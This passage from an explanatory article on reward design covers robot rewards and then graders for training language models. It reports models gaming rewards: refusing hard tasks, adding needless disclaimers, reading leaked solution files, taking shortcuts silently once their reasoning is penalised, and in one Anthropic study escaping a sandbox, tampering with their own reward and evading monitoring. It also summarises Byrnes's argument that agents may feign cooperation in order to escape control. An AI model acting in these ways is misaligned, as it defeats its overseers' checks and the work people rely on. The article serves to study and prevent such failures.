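| MuJoCo | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

The two low correlations seem to have opposite causes. In Assistax, the raters were too generous, because the camera often didn't show whether the tool was touching the person. In HumanoidBench, the handwritten reward was too high, because it gave credit for upright movement in the right direction even when people wouldn't call it walking.

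Nine of the 67 policies in this sample were humanoid policies that scored well while moving unnaturally. Two simple scripts scored about as well, so the fault was in the handwritten reward and not just in the language model's rewards. An Assistax arm had a less visible problem. It scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

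These figures are rough because there were only two raters, both of them authors. Their scores correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. The confidence interval for the Assistax correlation runs from 0 to 0.76. The result for the humanoids is more reliable, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible.

Lee and colleagues' method is meant to correct such behaviour during the search. In one task, a humanoid had to walk behind a package and push it to a target while staying in contact with it. Eureka's reward led the robot to throw the package. An early reward from the new method led the robot to lean its torso on the package, which counted as success. The model detected from the video that the hands were barely touching the package, and it changed the reward so that moving the package earned nothing unless both hands were on it.

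These are the averages over the four humanoid tasks they tested, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Reward | Match with instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Lee and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.42 |

The comparison of instruction-following is unfair to the human rewards because Lee and colleagues wrote the instructions for a benchmark that had none, so the human designers couldn't have aimed to satisfy them. The judge was also a language model, GPT-4.1. BIRD's researchers found that their own model judge agreed well with benchmark scores for poor policies, but its average error nearly doubled for the best ones, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1.

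### Rejecting bad rewards before training

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* describes CARD, a system that avoids training an agent on every candidate reward, which takes a lot of computation. CARD trains an agent on its first reward and stores the agent's successful and failed runs. It then checks whether each new reward scores the successes above the failures. If the share of correct comparisons is below a threshold, CARD skips training and sends the language model a report on the failed check. On 10 of 12 robot-arm tasks, agents trained on CARD's rewards did about as well as or better than agents trained on expert rewards.

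The check has a weakness that a designer should avoid copying. Successful runs often end early, so a failed run can collect more reward simply by lasting longer. CARD corrects for this by comparing the average reward per step. But an agent maximises its total, so the correction can hide a real loophole:

| Run | Steps | Total reward | Average per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 50 | 35 | 0.7 |
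| Hovers near the goal | 200 | 120 | 0.6 |

This reward passes CARD's check, yet an agent trained on it would do better to hover. Comparing totals would have exposed the problem.

Some checks on rewards are also weak because their comparisons are too easy. During development, BIRD tested whether each reward gave more to an expert's run than to a random one. All of the roughly 600 rewards passed, and removing the check made no difference to the results in a matched comparison. Current language models apparently seldom write a reward that scores random movement above expert performance. A more useful test would compare harder pairs, such as a slow success and a loop that collects reward without completing the task.

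### Describing the goal or comparing outcomes

Telling the model exactly what is wanted might avoid the search altogether. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested this in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, using Gemini 3 and three of the simulations Pan and colleagues had used: pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and motorway traffic. They chose two target rewards for each simulation. The model wrote a reward after seeing either no description of the target, a realistic description of the kind a careful person might write, or a very detailed one that another model had written from the target's code. They scored the model's rewards with TAC, using 500 simulated trajectories.

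A description helped with some targets, but more detail often made little difference. For an insulin target based on health risk, the score was 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic description and 0.21 with the detailed one. For a traffic target equal to the average speed, the score rose from 0.67 to 0.94 and then to a perfect 1.00.

One of the pandemic targets suggests why a detailed description can fail. The target penalises critical cases, strict rules, changes of rules, and tightening the rules when infections are very low. The description gave the correct relative weights for these penalties but didn't define "very low", which the target's code sets at 0.5 per cent of the population. The penalty is 10 points for tightening the rules when nobody is infected, but only 0.1 for a day under the strictest rules. A model that uses the wrong threshold will therefore apply by far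 the largest penalty at the wrong times.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' alternative, EARS, uses comparisons. First, two language models hold a structured conversation about what people might want and turn the answers into a few measurable terms. EARS then fits the terms' weights much as Shi and Knox propose, using judgments of which of two made-up outcomes is better. The two outcomes differ in at most two terms. For example, one might have few critical cases under a long lockdown, and the other more cases under looser rules.

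In the most practical version, a language model answers these questions after reading the written description. These are the TAC scores when both methods used the detailed description:

| Target | Model writes the reward | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with a penalty for unpopular tightening | About 0 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without that penalty | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, mainly health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
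| Insulin, mainly cost and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed with safe gaps and smooth driving | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

EARS gained most on the first insulin target and little on the more complicated traffic target. With the realistic description, it scored about 0 on that traffic target, while writing the reward directly scored 0.27. Comparisons therefore do not reliably help on every task.

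The researchers also tried answers calculated from the target rewards, which gave scores of 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic targets. Those scores may be too high, because the program that supplied the answers had been fitted to the same 500 trajectories used for scoring. The results in the table don't have this problem.

Both the choice of terms and the comparisons mattered. When the researchers skipped the conversation and used the simulator's raw measurements as terms, the score on the second pandemic target fell from 0.94 to about 0. This is some of the best evidence that a structured way of choosing terms can help, although it doesn't show that the conversation works better than asking a model for a short list.

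No people answered the questions in this study, and some of the imagined outcomes may be physically impossible, so it is unclear how well a doctor or a transport planner would answer them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also didn't train agents on the finished rewards, because training in these simulations took too much computation. Pan and colleagues had found in the same simulations that a reward can agree well with the true one across recorded behaviour and still make an agent trained on it behave badly.

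## Do the same practices hold for rewards used to train language models?

Most of the practices still hold, because much of this training relies on reward functions that people write by hand. A language model gets a task, such as fixing a bug, and a grader scores its answer. The model is the policy, and one attempt at the task, including all its reasoning and commands, is a trajectory. The grader often gives a score only at the end, so discounting and step penalties tend to matter less than they do for robots. But a model that works with files may be able to read or change files that its grader depends on.

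### What a handwritten grader looks like

*Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* (2026), a practitioner's tutorial, builds a grader for a model that extracts the date, province, type of event and number of people detained from military press releases. The score is the fraction of these fields that match an answer key, or 0 if the output isn't in the required data format. A check that ends the grading early, like this format check, is called a gate.

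The answer key contained errors. In 197 of 4,822 items it spelled the Afghan province of Paktia as "paktya", so a model that used the normal spelling would lose a mark. The tutorial converts known variants to one spelling before comparing them. It also uses an outside list to check that the province exists, because a list taken from the answer key would include the key's mistakes.

Where code can't judge an answer, another language model can score it against a written scoring guide, or rank several answers to the same task. According to the tutorial, production systems usually combine checks in code with the judge model's score, perhaps giving 30 per cent of the weight to the checks and 70 per cent to the score. The designer then has to choose these weights, as in a reward function for a robot.

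The tutorial also repeats examples of reward hacking from the e-commerce company Shopify. Shopify's model learned to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks, much as a walking robot may stand still to avoid falling. When a user wanted customers whose account status was "enabled", the model searched for customers with the word "enabled" in their tags.

### A grader that prefers short wrong answers

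Suppose a model has to write a function that decides whether a school timetable has a clash. The grader runs ten tests, six of them on timetables without a clash. It also rewards the required layout and penalises length, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes:

```python
def reward(passed, well_formed, tokens):
    return (  1.0 * passed / 10      # share of tests passed
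            + 0.5 * well_formed      # 1 if the layout is right, else 0
            - 0.001 * tokens )       # includes the model's reasoning

def repaired(passed, well_formed, tokens):
    if passed < 10 or not well_formed:
        return 0.0
    return 1.0 - 0.2 * min(tokens / 4000, 1.0)
```

Here are the scores for four answers:

| Answer | Tests passed | Tokens | First grader | Repaired grader |
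|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reasoning and a correct program | 10 | 1,200 | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| A program that always answers "no clash" | 6 | 40 | 1.06 | 0 |
| A program that crashes | 0 | 60 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Nothing at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the first grader, even the program that crashes scores higher than the correct one, because the correct one incurs the 0.001 penalty 1,200 times, for a total of 1.2.

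Cutting the length penalty to a tenth gives the correct program the highest reward, 1.38 against 1.10 for "no clash". The smaller penalty still isn't enough on hard tasks. If a careful attempt succeeds one time in five and otherwise fails every test, it earns 0.58 on average, so the model earns more by always answering "no clash". This is the same calculation as the break-even crash rate for a car.

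The repaired grader gives at least 0.8 to an answer that is both correct and properly laid out, and 0 to anything else, so an attempt with any chance of success is worth making. This makes the reward sparser, so the designer may need to start with easier tasks or give partial credit that a model can't earn by giving the same answer every time.

### Checking the grader

The rows of that table are the language-model version of trajectory tests. Before training, a designer can run the grader on an empty answer, a few trivial ones and several known-correct solutions. The correct solutions should differ in style, because a grader that accepts only the reference solution may be checking details the task doesn't require.

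Known-correct solutions also show whether a task can be solved at all. This matters because environments where a model can cheat, or can succeed only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). An environment here is a task together with its tools and grader.

Hidden tests catch programs that just list the expected outputs. If a program passes all ten visible tests but only three of ten hidden ones, it probably fits the visible tests without solving the task. The hidden tests must be stored where the model can't read or edit them.

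Reading high-scoring answers can reveal faults that no test was designed to catch. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic resumed from an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments.

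### How often graders are faulty

The most direct figure for real training also comes from Anthropic. The company froze changes to its production environments for about a month in April 2026 because it was building them faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Some of these problems may not involve the reward, so the share with a faulty reward could be lower than 10 per cent, though some faults also escaped detection. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automatic warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

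Public benchmarks for agents that work in a computer's command line have similar problems. For *Terminal Wrench* (2026), researchers ran more than 40,000 trials in which they told models to look for ways to cheat. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) report similar audits, including results for the widely used Terminal Bench 2.0:

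| Audit | Tasks tried | Tasks with an exploit | In Terminal Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Terminal Wrench*, April | 1,860 | 331 (18%) | Not given separately |
| *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, June | 1,968 | 323 (16%) | 13 of 89 (15%) |
| *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, October | 1,860 | 409 (22%) | 47 of 89 (53%) |

These three estimates are probably not independent, because all three papers report exactly 3,632 successful exploits. They seem to count much the same runs in different ways. The overall shares are close, but the gap between 13 and 47 for one benchmark is too wide to treat either number as settled. The figures also measure how many graders a model can fool when asked to, not how often it would cheat unasked.

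Repairing a grader once may not be enough, because many of the faulty tasks had several distinct exploits, such as reading the answer from an unguarded file or replacing a system program with a fake. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* therefore alternates between attack and repair, and applies a fix found on one task to others with the same weakness. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* adds that a repair may block legitimate solutions, so the designer should rerun the known-correct answers after each repair.

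There is less evidence on how repairs affect the trained model. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew were hackable. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own reward function and tried to get around safety monitoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. This is good evidence that training concentrated on faulty graders does harm, but it doesn't measure the benefit of fixing the faulty tenth of a normal mixture. Anthropic also gives no rates of hacking before and after its repairs.

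Faulty graders are also unlikely to explain every failure. Fortune (2026) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic had pointed to their training environments as one source of that summer's security incidents, in which models broke into real computer systems. Anthropic later investigated why the models in its own incidents tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and found no single root cause. This tendency did not increase during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the environments weren't directly rewarding it.

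### Penalising the visible sign of a fault

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that is about to cheat often mentions it there. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

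*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more detail from the model's safety card. The 61 per cent fall was in the frequency of hacking-related terms, not in the number of hacks. Solution features associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. If the number of hacks rose in proportion, silent hacks became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not an input to the reward, the model mentioned hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the fall in mentions. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model.

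A little arithmetic shows why a stronger penalty wouldn't have helped. Say an honest attempt succeeds 40 per cent of the time and earns 1 when it does, while a shortcut always earns 1. With a penalty of 0.8 for mentioning the shortcut, the returns are:

- honest attempt: 0.4
- shortcut, mentioned: 0.2
- shortcut, not mentioned: 1.0

The penalty makes honesty score higher than a shortcut the model takes openly, but a shortcut it takes silently scores higher than both, however large the penalty is. The Roomba got round the same kind of penalty by learning to drive backwards. Claude used disclaimers to game the opposite kind of reward, a bonus for visible signs of honesty.

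The designer should therefore repair the grader so that the shortcut earns no reward, and keep any sign of the shortcut in the written reasoning out of the reward. The reasoning can then still show where the grader needs repair. Google draws the same conclusion and does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Keeping reasoning out of the reward is hard to ensure, and Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained on written reasoning in some of its own runs. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that such mistakes give a misleading picture of how well-behaved current models are.

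Some newer methods instead limit what a model learns from the hacks that a monitor detects. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) confine that learning to a set of parameters that they delete after training. They have tried this only with small models and simple monitors.

### Planting exploits that a program can detect

People and judge models both miss cases of reward hacking, which makes it hard to measure. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced a way to avoid this problem in text-based games by planting an exploit and automatically recording whether a model uses it. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the idea to 89 realistic programming and command-line tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*.

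They put a folder called "admin" among the files the model could see, with the reference solution and the tests inside, as if someone had left them there by mistake. Software logged every attempt to read or write those files. Five models tried each task once under five sets of instructions. The table shows the share of completed runs in which the model used the leaked files:

| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
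|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

Roth and colleagues consider the second column of results the most realistic, because a designer can always ask a model not to cheat but seldom knows which exploit to forbid. Asking roughly halved the cheating rate for four models. Gemini's rate rose, but this could be chance because each cell had fewer than 90 runs.

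The first column is harder to interpret. A note in the folder explained what the files were for but didn't forbid opening them, so a model with no other warning could reasonably have thought they were fair to use. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it, but the log records this the same way as silent copying.

Exact prohibitions worked best but still left gaps. In one task where GLM-5.2 was instructed not to read the folder's contents, it ran the solution script and then reasoned that the rule covered reading but not running. The instruction described a method of cheating instead of the outcome to avoid, which is the mistake the "what, not how" rule is meant to prevent.

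All these rates are lower bounds, because the log detects only the planted exploits. A model's hacking rate also depends heavily on the evaluation, so these rates are a poor guide to other kinds of cheating. Roth and colleagues gave four of the models two other evaluations. In one, the tests contradicted the task description, so a model could pass only by cheating, and the models did so on 78 to 100 per cent of tasks. In the other, they cheated at most 2 per cent of the time. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most with the leaked files and least when the tests contradicted the task description.

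A designer could also plant exploits in training tasks as an early warning. The Argon result suggests that the reward should not depend on whether the model uses them, since a model penalised for opening planted files might only learn to recognise them.

### Can rewards for outward behaviour make a capable agent safe?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks graders of this kind will eventually fail, however carefully people write them. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. Nearly all the rewards in this field, from step penalties to test suites, are behaviorist.

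His argument starts from the fact that such a reward can't distinguish a penalty for stealing from a penalty for getting caught. Suppose each theft adds 1 to the reward and getting caught subtracts 10. A clumsy thief who gets caught half the time averages −4 per theft, while a careful one who gets caught once in fifty thefts averages 0.8. Not stealing earns 0, so training favours careful theft over honesty. A penalty of 100 would deter the careful thief, but not one who gets caught once in a thousand thefts and still averages 0.9.

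Byrnes expects an agent trained this way to learn the general lesson that breaking rules is good when nobody notices. A sufficiently capable agent would then act cooperative while looking for a chance to escape control. He makes this argument mainly about a future kind of AI that learns as the human brain does. He extends it to language models only if their abilities come overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning rather than from the earlier stage in which they learn to predict text.

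He points out that people often behave well even when nobody could ever find out. He attributes this to innate rewards that respond to a person's thoughts, such as imagining a friend's approval. He wants researchers to look for reward functions that likewise depend on what happens inside the agent, but he doesn't claim to have one that works. The Argon run is a warning here as well. Once the reward depended on the model's written reasoning, which seems to show what happens inside it, the model changed what it wrote and kept taking shortcuts.

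The best reply is that the evidence is mixed on whether undetected cheating leads to a general disposition to deceive. Anthropic's model trained on 80 hackable environments fits Byrnes's prediction fairly well. But *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* repeated an earlier experiment of this kind with openly available models, and found that they consistently learned to hack their rewards without consistently becoming misaligned in other ways. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tested for a different effect, whether reinforcement learning makes a model care more about pleasing its grader than about the intended task. It was a small replication, on the open model Olmo 3, of a test devised by Apollo Research and OpenAI, and it did not find the effect.

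Anthropic also reports that adding environments designed to teach good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a test the model hadn't trained on. So training can improve conduct beyond the cases it covers, at least in current models, which also learn a lot from text. Byrnes could answer that such a test also measures only what its designers can detect.

Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, takes a position between the two in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*. Schoen thinks today's models mostly pursue reward or the grader's approval and are not covertly working towards a lasting goal of their own. But a model with such a goal could behave exactly the same way, and Schoen expects the two kinds of model to become harder to tell apart as laboratories train models on much longer tasks.
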